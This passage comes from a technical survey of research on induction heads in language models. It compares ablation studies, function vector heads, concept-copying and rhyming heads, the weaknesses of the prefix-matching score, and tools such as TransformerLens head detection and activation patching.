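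The paper's text gives 18.3 points as the largest drop from removing heads in the two-label word tasks with ten examples. In its results table, however, that figure is from the knockout experiment, and the largest drop from removing heads is 32.2 points.

The knockout blocked each token from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens of its own category. In the word tasks, the categories included fruits and animals as well as labels, colons and line breaks. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage in most tasks as removing the heads. In InternLM2, it did more damage than removing them. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that these heads depend on the induction pattern. The extra damage may also occur because a head with blocked attention still produces output, but from the wrong tokens.

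The knockout would also disable a head that finds labels by some means other than induction. Every label follows a colon, so stopping the final colon from attending to the tokens after earlier colons prevents the head from reading any label at that position. The reported results don't include a comparison that blocks the same number of other positions, or one that blocks the same positions in random heads. The knockout is therefore good evidence that these heads need to read the labels, but weaker evidence that they find them by induction.

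Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and measured how much adding ten examples to the prompt improved accuracy. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing Llama's top 1% of heads cut this improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. In the sentiment task, removing the top heads cut the improvement by 113%, so the examples slightly lowered accuracy.

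Some tasks did not fit the pattern. For hate speech detection, removing Llama's top heads did no more damage than removing random ones. In InternLM2, removing a random 3% of heads reduced the benefit of adding examples in a pronoun task more than removing the top 3% did. This was partly because the random ablation improved accuracy without examples, which makes the benefit of adding them look smaller.

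### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt dispute that induction heads are the main source of few-shot learning. They compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector represents a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Researchers can extract it from the outputs of certain heads while the model reads examples of the task. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

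The test for these heads has three steps:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts for the same task.
2. Take other prompts for that task and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer show what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompts with the average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over tasks and classed the top 2% of heads as function vector heads. They classed the top 2% on repeated random tokens as induction heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, 5% to 15% of the induction heads were also function vector heads.

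Even so, the induction and function vector scores were related. In most models, a typical function vector head ranked above 90% to 95% of all heads by induction score, and the reverse was also true. A list of the top 10% of induction heads could therefore include many function vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated 1% to 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to find the function vector heads. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy the most, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads reduced it more than removing random heads. They then removed induction heads again but kept the top 2% of function vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. When they instead removed function vector heads and kept the top induction heads, accuracy still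 fell considerably.

The comparison favours function vector heads because their score measures how much a head improves answers on few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. We should expect heads chosen for their effect on few-shot prompts to matter more for few-shot learning. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents a head from scoring well because of one particular task, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The finding that removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads doesn't depend on this advantage.

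Induction heads may still help function vector heads develop. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function vector heads into induction heads.

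One suggestion is that induction might be a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, a head might add a new function without giving up induction, and its induction score could fall because it now does both. Removing heads from a trained model can't show which explanation is right. A proposed test is to remove induction heads during training and check whether function vector heads still form.

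### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj and colleagues studied a task much closer to what induction heads do on random tokens. They gave eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by the middle word again. They measured how likely each model was to continue with each word on the list, averaged over 5,000 orderings.

Five of the eight models clearly favoured the word that had followed the repeated one, but even they gave it a small probability. The highest was 7.1%, in Gemma's base model. Removing that model's 100 top-scoring heads reduced the probability to 0.2%, which is what each word would get if all 500 were equally likely. But removing 100 random heads also reduced it, to 0.5%. The contrast was clearer in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the probability fell from about 4.4% to 1.4% without the top-scoring heads but rose to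 6.9% without random ones. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally work against induction.

The reported results for more than 100 removed heads may be unreliable. For several models, the probabilities barely change between 100 and 300 removed heads, and some alternate between the same two values. This would be surprising if the experiment had removed up to 200 more heads, so it may not have done so.

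In the second experiment, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, with each list followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Only Llama and Qwen learned this reliably. The table shows how likely they were to follow a recalled letter with the next one on the list.

| Model | Intact | 50 top heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 top heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
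|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing the 50 top-scoring heads did more damage than removing 50 random heads in every model. But the results varied widely between prompts, and random removal sometimes did more damage. In the base Llama model, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing the top 25. At 100 heads, about a tenth of all the heads in Llama, random removal also seriously damaged three of the four models, and in the instruction-tuned Qwen it did more damage than targeted removal. Ablations this large therefore provide little evidence about any particular kind of head.

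Llama barely favoured the next word in the 500-word test but copied the short lists almost perfectly. A model can therefore have working induction heads even if it responds weakly to a single repeated word.

The implausibly high induction scores that Bajaj and colleagues report, discussed earlier, also cast some doubt on which heads they removed. Their average score for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B is 0.34, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 0.3 or higher. If the ranking of the heads is right despite the odd scale, the ablation results are unaffected.

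### Why the conclusions differ

The studies measure in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts ordinary text as it sees more of it. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, meaning accuracy on tasks taught by examples, and also repeated the older measurement. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the older measure more than removing function vector heads did, which is the opposite of the few-shot result. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason for the apparent disagreement. The difference between the two kinds of head on the older measure also shrank in larger models, so even on that measure, the importance of induction heads may not carry over to the largest models.

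Crosbie and Shutova also used few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain the disagreement with their results. They did not check whether their top heads were also function vector heads. If some were, losing those could account for part of the drop in accuracy. Repeating their experiment with function vector heads left intact would test this.

But keeping those heads in place can also hide a real effect of induction. Some heads score highly on both tests, and such a head might help with a task because it performs induction. The exclusion rule assigns all of that head's contribution to the function vector mechanism. The result shows that the remaining induction heads are not needed, but doesn't show what the shared heads do.

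The tasks probably matter too, although Yin and Steinhardt don't list this among their reasons. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is always one of a few labels, and the prompt normally contains each label several times. A head can help by finding a similar example and copying its label. When the task is to translate a word or name its opposite, the answer usually isn't in the prompt, so copying can't supply it. List recall is about the most favourable task for induction, because the answer is always in the prompt and only its position matters.

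The studies also chose their random control heads differently. Crosbie and Shutova matched theirs by layer. Yin and Steinhardt drew theirs from the whole model in the main comparison and tested particular layers separately. Bajaj and colleagues don't report matching by layer, so their comparison may partly reflect which layers the heads are in.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that larger models use the detected heads when the answer, or something close to it, appears earlier in the prompt. They don't support the broader claim that induction heads produce most few-shot learning in large models.

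### How much of a detected head the simple account explains

Removing a head shows whether it matters but not how it works. Scherlis's replication, described earlier, tested the simple account by replacing a head's attention with an idealised version. The fraction of the loss difference that this recovers is

(loss with the head removed − loss with the replacement) / (loss with the head removed − original loss).

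A replacement that works as well as the real head scores 100%, and one that works no better than removing the head scores 0%. The previous-token head's replacement scored 99%, and the induction head's scored 65% to 75%, depending on the matching rule. The induction head also copied tokens similar in meaning to the attended one, and a rule that covers only exact copies misses this behavior.

Redwood later tested more of the mechanism with causal scrubbing. In this method, the researcher states which parts of the model's computation matter, then replaces everything else with values from a different text. If the researcher is right, these replacements should hardly change the loss. Unlike ablating a whole head, causal scrubbing can separately test what the head uses to form its queries, keys and output.

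The experiments used an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. The researchers tested it on web text, at tokens where induction tends to predict the next token much better than common word pairs do. The loss was originally 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

The standard account claims that the induction heads' output depends only on the identity of the attended token, their queries only on the identity of the current token, and their keys only on what the previous-token head wrote about the token one place back. These claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79% when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together. The researchers then relaxed the account step by step.

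| Account of what the induction heads use | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard two-head account | 35% |
| Also allow the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also allow queries and keys to use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also treat heads that attend to copies of the current token as if they attended to the current token | 86% |
| Also allow for some exceptions in the previous-token head | 89% |

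Most of the missing performance therefore came from ordinary details that the two-head explanation omits. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads rely on this changed representation and also use more than one token of context, as Scherlis had found.

The previous-token head did not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". It also behaved unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops.

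The 35% is consistent with the 65% to 75% from Scherlis's replication. He replaced only the induction head's attention pattern, whereas the scrubbing experiment restricted everything the head could use. The two experiments also used different text. Redwood's figures apply only to tokens where induction is especially useful, and the recovered share was lower across all tokens.

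## What the score misses and what it wrongly suggests

The removal experiments show that high-scoring heads can be vital for one task and almost irrelevant to another. One reason is that the prefix-matching score measures a single behaviour on repeated random tokens, which are a very unusual input. A high score can make it seem that a head only does induction. Heads with low scores can still behave in ways closely related to induction, and two heads with the same score can work quite differently.

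### What a high-scoring head does on ordinary text

*Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that some heads may process context in complicated ways on natural text and fall back on induction when the tokens are random, because nothing else in the context helps. The test would then not show what such a head does on natural text.

The essay offers this as a suspicion, and "falling back" could mean two things. A head might have several separate behaviours, with induction as the last resort, or it might follow one broad rule that looks like induction on random tokens. Suppose a head finds the earlier word closest in meaning to the current one and attends to the word after it. In a repeated random sequence, the closest match to a token is nearly always its own earlier copy, so this head would get a high score by following its usual rule.

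The translation head in Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model, which scored 0.85 on prefix matching, seems more like it follows one broad rule. When the input contains the same sentence in several languages, its attention tracks the corresponding words in the earlier versions, even where the languages put adjectives and nouns in a different order. Only some high-scoring heads do this, and a researcher has to give the model parallel sentences to find out which ones, because random-token scores don't distinguish them.

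Many heads also do more than one thing. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. Kissane et al. looked at the ten features most closely tied to each head and found that all ten were closely related to one another in only 14 heads. They therefore estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

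That figure depends on one person's strict judgement of which features are related, but one case was confirmed without the autoencoder. Head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero) copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also helps to complete web addresses. On test sets for both tasks, removing this head did more damage than removing any other head in its layer. A random-token test could at best detect the copying, not the head's role in completing web addresses.

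### Four high-scoring heads in one sentence

*Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small all rank in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying. All four are induction heads by the behavioural definition, but they do different jobs when the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went" and signal that "John" is a repeated name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 use this signal to steer heads 9.6 and 9.9 away from "John". Wang and colleagues traced this route with path patching, which replaces a head's output along one path through the model and leaves its other paths unchanged.

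Heads 9.6 and 9.9 attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit. These two heads and a third with the same function place an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. An ordinary induction head would attend to "the" here, because "to the" appears earlier in the sentence.

Wang and colleagues also tested what information the early heads pass on by replacing the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from other sentences. When the other sentence had a different name in the same place, the model's preference for the right answer hardly changed. When the repeated name was in a different place, the preference fell nearly as far as it did when they replaced the outputs of the heads in layers 7 and 8. In this task, the early heads mainly transmit where the name appeared before, and the identity of the token matters little.

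Wang and colleagues did not determine exactly what this position signal is, but Kissane and colleagues found that it encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". They replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with the output from a sentence that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Compared with setting the output to zero, this preserved 93% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Using the output from a sentence that differed only in replacing "and" with "alongside" preserved just 43%. These replacements affected every head in the two layers, so the induction heads may not carry the whole signal.

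The four heads illustrate two different mistakes. For 5.5, the score correctly indicates where the head attends, even on ordinary text. In a random sample of training text, Kissane and colleagues examined the places where the head gave at least 30% of its attention to a token other than the start token. In most of them, it was attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. The mistake would be assuming that the model uses the head's output only to predict the copied token.

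For heads 9.6 and 9.9, the score doesn't even indicate where they attend in the name task. They may default to induction when the tokens are random. Or they may, like the suppressing head in layer 10, attend to the earlier copy of a token that other induction heads have already predicted. A researcher could test this second explanation by removing the earlier induction heads and measuring the scores again. A sharp drop would suggest that 9.6 and 9.9 don't match prefixes themselves.

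A high score also doesn't show which mechanism a head uses, and some of GPT-2's heads may use pointer arithmetic instead of the standard two-head circuit. In the name task, Wang and colleagues found that the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 depend on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. They also looked for heads that influence the queries, as pointer arithmetic would require, and found no significant effect. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 therefore seem to use the standard circuit in this task, though other heads in the model may not.

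### Heads that match on sound or meaning

Some heads behave much like induction heads without needing an exact earlier copy of the current token. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a viewer for attention heads and try it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They found that induction heads in the early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers made looser matches.

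One middle-layer head matches rhymes. In a passage of verse, its attention was strongest at "gleam", although the word had not appeared before. From the second token of "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream".

Luger and colleagues broke this attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. In a literal induction head, the largest contributions would come from pairs such as "the current token is X" and "this token follows X". In the rhyming head, the largest came from an "-ea" sound at the end of a line paired with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head matched similar sounds rather than identical tokens, but its OV circuit worked just as in literal induction, detecting that the attended token was a line break and raising the logit of a line break.

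The same head also does ordinary induction. At the "'m" of "I'm", it attends to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". Other heads in the model match words across languages, opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

Luger and colleagues looked for induction heads using the natural-text induction score, which counts only matches between identical tokens, so attention from "gleam" to the line after "dream" doesn't raise it. They say the score is still useful but doesn't track fuzzy induction. The random-token score has the same limitation, but fuzzy heads don't necessarily score low on it, because a head that matches on meaning can also match identical tokens, as the translation head does. A head that responds only to line-ending sounds would find almost nothing to match in a random sequence.

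The detailed account of the rhyming head comes from one example, and the feature names are people's interpretations. For another head in the same work, similar breakdowns of single examples missed a limit on when the head acts. A good further test would be to replace "dream" in the verse with a word that doesn't rhyme. The head should then stop attending to the line break after that word.

### Heads that copy whole words

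A random sequence contains multi-token words only by chance, so the standard test can miss heads that specialise in copying such words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* calls these concept induction heads and describes a test for them that measures each head's effect on the output instead of its attention.

Suppose the word is "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing".

1. Write a random sequence followed by the whole word, then a line break, then the same random sequence followed by "w". For example, the input could be "lamp ochre seven drift waxwing", a line break, and "lamp ochre seven drift w".
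2. Make a corrupted version by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens. The model now has no earlier "waxwing" to copy.
3. Run the model on both versions and record each head's output at the second "drift", just before "w".
4. Run the corrupted version again, but give one head its output from the intact version at that position.
5. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after "w".

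A head that copies only the next token would copy "w", which is already in the input. If a head raises the probability of "ax", it has probably carried information about the whole word. The head's concept copying score is the average rise in probability over 1,024 names of people and things. The researchers also calculated a token copying score by replacing the word with random tokens and measuring the rise in the first token's probability.

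Heads' scores for token copying and concept copying were unrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Choosing the best token copiers is therefore a poor way to find concept copiers. To check that the concept heads were not just copying lists of tokens, the researchers measured whether any head raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. Some did, but the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names.

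Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane", where the model is more likely to store the meaning of the whole word. The prefix-matching score counts only attention to the next token. Some of the top concept heads in Llama-2-7B still gave the next random token up to 20% of their attention, probably too little to pass a threshold of 0.3. A few heads seem to copy both tokens and words.

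The effects of single heads are small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points, about ten times the effect of the runner-up. The case for two kinds of head depends more on removing them in groups. The researchers gave the models a list of ten words and then a second list that translated, copied or otherwise changed them. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with their averages.

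| Task, Llama-2-7B | Without the top concept heads | Without the top token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little effect |
| Copying random tokens | little effect | fails |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |

The model can still copy English words after either type of head is removed, because it can copy them by token or by meaning. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but removing token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with meaning too.

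After the researchers removed the top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form with the same meaning. Prefix matching would help find the heads that keep a copy exact, but it would miss many of those that preserve the meaning.

In both Llama models, the top concept head was also the top function vector head, but the two groups of heads seem to affect translation differently. Transferring the outputs of concept heads from one translation prompt to another made the model translate a different word into the same language, while transferring the outputs of function vector heads made it translate the same word into a different language.

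### Other heads that a low score can hide

The random-token score averages over the whole vocabulary, so it can also miss a head that does induction only on certain tokens. If a head did perfect induction for 5% of tokens and none for the rest, it would score about 0.05. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility for a small two-layer model, where they found hundreds of features that each seem to predict one token by induction. One of them responds to the second "black" in a text that already contains "blackboard", and predicts "board". Nearly all of this feature's activity came from a single head that also passes the random-token test. Other heads might do induction for only a few tokens and fail the test. Scoring names, numbers and punctuation separately would help to find such heads.

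Some low-scoring heads depend on distant context in ways that nobody has explained. An author's comment on *Some common confusion about induction heads* described a test for this dependence in GPT-2 small. The test replaces the distant part of one head's input with text from an unrelated passage, then measures how much worse the model predicts the next tokens. Some heads with low induction scores were sensitive to this change. The results were unpublished at the time, and it was unclear whether these heads did something like induction or something else.

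### How long a match a head needs

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, which could be mistaken for duplicates. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the features tied to head 5.1 mostly involved longer matches, such as predicting C after the second AB in "ABC ... AB". They then tested both heads on random tokens and varied the length of the match.

With a single matching token, head 5.1 gave the induction target less than 30% of its attention, while head 5.5 gave it about 70%. With longer matches, head 5.1's share rose to over 70%. Its direct contribution to the correct token's logit also rose sharply, while head 5.5's stayed about the same.

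The standard test hides this difference, because every query in the second copy except the first has a match of at least two tokens.

Kissane and colleagues checked their result on real text. They found passages with the pattern "ABC ... AB" and replaced the second A with a random token, which left only B to match. Head 5.1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43. This is strong evidence because only that one token changed, so losing the match on A must have caused the drop.

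Needing a longer match could make a head more reliable, because a common word such as "the" may be followed by many different words in a text, while "over the" is followed by fewer. The difference in match length also means that the two heads can only partly replace each other. If a researcher removed head 5.5, head 5.1 could probably compensate in long repetitions but not after a single matching word.

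### Which earlier copy a head prefers

With only two copies of a sequence, every token in the second copy has one earlier occurrence, so a head that prefers the latest occurrence and a head that prefers the first will get the same score.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and studied a group of induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 mostly attended to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first. Head 4 spread its attention about equally over all the repetitions. Head 7 did the same but also attended to the tokens around the expected target.

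A head's preference for a particular earlier copy can distort its score in tests with more than two copies. In a four-copy test that counts only attention to the most recent match, a head that always attends to the first copy would score 0.33, because the first copy is the most recent only while the model processes the second. Measuring attention to each earlier copy separately avoids this problem.

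Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words in the third repetition, and heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to that repetition. In another test, they presented three scrambled versions of the phrase, three times each, in mixed order. A head that matched only the current token would attend equally to all three versions, because they contain the same tokens. Most of the heads attended more to earlier copies of the current version.

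Head 7 began to do this only after the first three phrases, which Saanum and Schulz interpret as a sign of learning during the prompt. The delay may simply reflect the order of the phrases. In their example order (A, B, A, C and so on), only the third of those phrases has an earlier copy of the same version, so there was little opportunity for a preference to appear. Matching on two or more tokens, as head 5.1 does in GPT-2 small, would also distinguish the versions without any learning during the prompt.

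The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* describes a more controlled test in a two-layer attention-only model. The input has the form [A][B]...[A][C]...[A], with random tokens in between, so A has two possible successors. The first A stays in the same place while the second moves closer to the end. The model gave B and C about the same probability when the second A was far from the end, but gave C a clearly higher probability when the second A was within four tokens of the end. The induction head's attention to C rose in the same way.

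This preference for recent tokens remained when the author removed the position encodings and switched off almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads. The author suggests that it comes from averaging. Many first-layer heads spread their attention over all earlier tokens, and an average of unrelated vectors gets shorter as their number grows. With equally long vectors, an average of 50 is about a fifth as long as an average of two. The second layer could therefore use length to distinguish early positions from late ones without position encodings. If so, the preference for recent copies may be a side effect of the architecture rather than a strategy the model learned.

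### Random tokens and ordinary text compared

The natural-text induction score seems to solve part of the problem, because it measures heads on the kind of text that models process in practice. Luger and colleagues define it as a head's average attention from the second A to the first B wherever the text contains [A][B]...[A][B]. A head that falls back on induction only when given random tokens should score low.

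On natural text, the score also counts attention with causes that random tokens exclude, such as the learned link between "Mrs" and surnames. Counting only the places where B does appear again makes the problem worse, because grammar and topic often make B likely there too.

Counting the other places as well would cause a different problem, because it would lower a head's score for attending elsewhere even when that is sensible. In a million tokens of text, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places where the "board" feature did not respond despite the induction pattern. They checked all 68 by hand and found that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because another token had a stronger case of induction.

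The natural-text score also depends on which texts the researcher uses. Common words account for many of the repetitions in ordinary prose, so a head that works mainly on names could score low even if it works very well. The same head might score much higher on source code, where variable names recur often.

It is therefore best to measure both scores and look at the heads where they disagree. A head that scores high on random tokens but low on text can follow the rule but may rarely use it. One that scores low on random tokens but high on text probably relies on other cues, or does induction only for certain tokens. Kissane and colleagues' experiment on real passages shows how to decide between such explanations by changing a single token, which breaks the match but leaves the other cues in place.

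### A score for finding candidates

One reply to these criticisms is that the score was never meant to describe everything a head does. *Some common confusion about induction heads* guesses that Anthropic's researchers chose a continuous score for this reason. On this view, a high score identifies a head worth studying, and researchers then have to study the head to establish its role.

This is a good defence of the score against the complaint that high-scoring heads also do other things. The four heads in GPT-2 small all mattered in the name task, so a researcher who started with the highest-scoring heads would have found important parts of the mechanism. The defence works less well for low-scoring heads, because a researcher who starts with the highest scores may never reach the concept heads or the unexplained context-sensitive ones.

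The score doesn't measure how much induction a head does on ordinary text. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the head's work is induction, or that the head matters twice as much as one that scores 0.4. The table lists common signs that a score is misleading and a test for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| High score on random tokens, low score on text | The head rarely uses induction on ordinary text | Find the passages where the head attends most strongly and count the literal matches |
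| Removing a high-scoring head affects predictions that involve no copying | Later heads use its output for another purpose | Replace its output along one path at a time |
| A late-layer head scores high but attends elsewhere in real tasks | It may follow predictions that earlier heads have already made | Remove the earlier induction heads and measure its score again |
| Low score on random tokens, high score on text | The head uses familiar word pairs, or does induction only for some tokens | Change one matching token in real passages, and score different kinds of token separately |
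| Removing a low-scoring head harms translation or the use of synonyms | The head copies whole words or matches on meaning | Measure its concept copying score, and try parallel sentences |
| Two heads have similar scores, but removing them has different effects | They need matches of different lengths, or prefer different earlier copies | Vary the length of the match, and try [A][B]...[A][C]...[A] |

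## Why a detector for one kind of head is easier to build than a general tool

Once researchers have written the prefix-matching scan, they can run it on almost any model without further thought. To test whether a score is misleading, they have to first suspect a problem and then design an experiment to check for it. Nanda describes this as a contrast between specific and general techniques. A specific technique identifies a single kind of circuit, and his example is prefix matching on repeated random tokens. A general technique works on many circuits, including ones that nobody has identified yet. Nanda finds general techniques much more exciting, other things being equal, but says specific ones can be much easier to create and are still very useful.

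### What makes induction easy to test for

The induction test is easy to build for four reasons.

1. Researchers had already described the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues worked out what induction heads do in small models before anyone scanned a large one.
2. A researcher can make an input on which the behaviour has one correct target. Repeated random tokens are such an input.
3. The target is at a known position, so a program can find it without understanding the text.
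4. Success is a single number for each head, which makes it possible to rank heads and compare models.

Someone studying an unfamiliar head doesn't know which texts make it active or which attended positions matter, so they have no specific attention pattern to score.

General tools may analyse the wrong unit. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads and are hard to see in any one of them, though they have no confirmed example in a real language model. A prefix-matching scan avoids this problem because it only tests whether each individual head shows a particular pattern.

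A general tool is also harder to build because a circuit can involve any group of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs, 487,344 possible groups of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups of any size, not counting the MLPs. A prefix-matching scan produces only 144 scores, one per head, all from the same few runs. It doesn't have to search groups of heads because it ignores which earlier heads an induction head depends on.

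### Matching attention to a template

The same recipe works for other heads if a researcher can say in advance where those heads should attend. The `detect_head` function in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.head_detector` module does this by comparing each head's attention pattern with a template. The template is a matrix of the same size, with a 1 wherever the head should attend and a 0 everywhere else.

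Three templates are built in, and the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) shows how the function constructs them:

- The previous-token template has a 1 one place back from every query.
- The duplicate-token template has a 1 wherever an earlier token is identical to the current one.
- The induction template is the duplicate-token template moved one column to the right.

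Users can also supply their own template. The function builds the duplicate-token and induction templates from its input tokens, so it accepts any text that contains repeats.

The default score is the share of a head's total attention that falls on the template. This score is easy to interpret for a previous-token head, which has a target at nearly every position. For an induction head, the total also includes attention from queries in the first copy, which have no target. With a start token and two copies of 50 random tokens, only 50 of the 101 queries have a target, so a perfect induction head would score about 0.50 instead of 1.

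An option to ignore attention to the start token brings the perfect head's score back up to 1, but it also inflates the scores of weak heads. Suppose a head attends only to the start token during the first copy, then gives 10% of its attention to the induction target and 90% to the start token during the second. If we ignore the start token, all the remaining attention is on the target, so this head also scores 1.

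The function has an alternative score, based on the average difference between the attention pattern and the template. Calculated from the code with the start token ignored, this score would be 1 for the perfect head, 0.55 for the weak head and 0.50 for a head that attends only to the start token. TransformerLens recommends the default score for quick exploration and the alternative for precise work. For induction heads, it is simpler to average the induction stripe over the second copy, as in the earlier recipes.

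### Retrieval heads and successor heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) was partly inspired by induction heads and looked for heads that copy facts out of long documents. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the test, which has four steps.

1. Insert a short passage containing the answer to a question (the "needle") at a random place in a long text about other things (the "haystack").
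2. Ask the question and let the model write its answer.
3. For each token the model writes, find the position that each head attends to most. If this position is in the needle and contains the same token, the head has copied that token.
4. Divide the number of needle tokens that the head copied by the length of the needle.

This test has the same four advantages as the induction test, but it is cruder because it checks only whether the right token gets the most attention. A head that gives that token 40% of its attention gets full credit if no other position gets more, while a head that gives it 45% gets no credit if another position gets 50%.

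Ordinary induction heads should also do well on this test. After the model has written the first token of the needle, an induction head would attend to the second, which is the next one to copy. A high retrieval score therefore doesn't show that a head does anything beyond induction. Looking separately at the first copied token would help, because the model hasn't yet started to repeat the needle at that point.

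Successor heads move one step along a familiar order, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "2" to "3". For these heads, the known answer is an output token instead of a position. A researcher can pass the model's early representation of "Monday" through a head's OV circuit and check whether the head favours "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads* (2023), head 0 of layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B scored eight times as high as the next head, so the exact cut-off hardly matters.

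### When the target depends on meaning

All these tests need someone to write down the correct answer before the model runs, which gets harder when the answer depends on what the text means. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the retrieval score counts only strict copying, so it can miss heads that find a relevant passage for the model to paraphrase or reason about. For example, if the needle is "The shop shuts at six" and the model answers "It closes at 18:00", attending to "six" doesn't raise a head's score, because the model didn't write "six". Counting all attention to the needle would include this head, but also heads that attend there for unrelated reasons.

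Researchers can still test for some kinds of meaning if they name them first. *Head Pursuit* (2025) starts with a named property, such as colours or numbers, and scores every head by how well it matches a set of directions associated with that property. Reversing the high-scoring heads' contributions made the model worse at related tasks, and strengthening them made the property more common in its output.

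Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, score heads from their weights, without running the model. They tested 20 predefined operations, such as mapping a country to its capital, in six language models. Their method found heads for some of these operations that earlier studies had overlooked.

The rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is an example of what this approach would miss. A researcher could easily write verses with known rhymes and measure attention to the right line endings, but would first have to think of rhyme as something a head might match, which is the harder part.

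### Direct logit attribution and activation patching

General tools don't require a description of the head in advance, but they still need other things from the researcher.

Direct logit attribution, Nanda's example of a general technique, applies the calculation behind the copying score to every component and to whichever token the researcher wants to explain. It needs only one run of the model but, like the copying score, misses effects that pass through later layers. In the name task with John and Mary, it would highlight heads 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small but largely miss induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

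Activation patching can find these earlier heads. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which name appears twice. They save a component's output from one prompt, insert it while the model processes the other, and measure how much the prediction changes. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs, or about 2,000 if the researcher tests each position of a 14-token prompt separately.

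The result shows that a component matters for the difference between the two prompts, but not what the component does. Nanda also gives the example of a head that attends somewhere only if two conditions are both true, where changing just one could give the wrong impression.

### Automated circuit discovery

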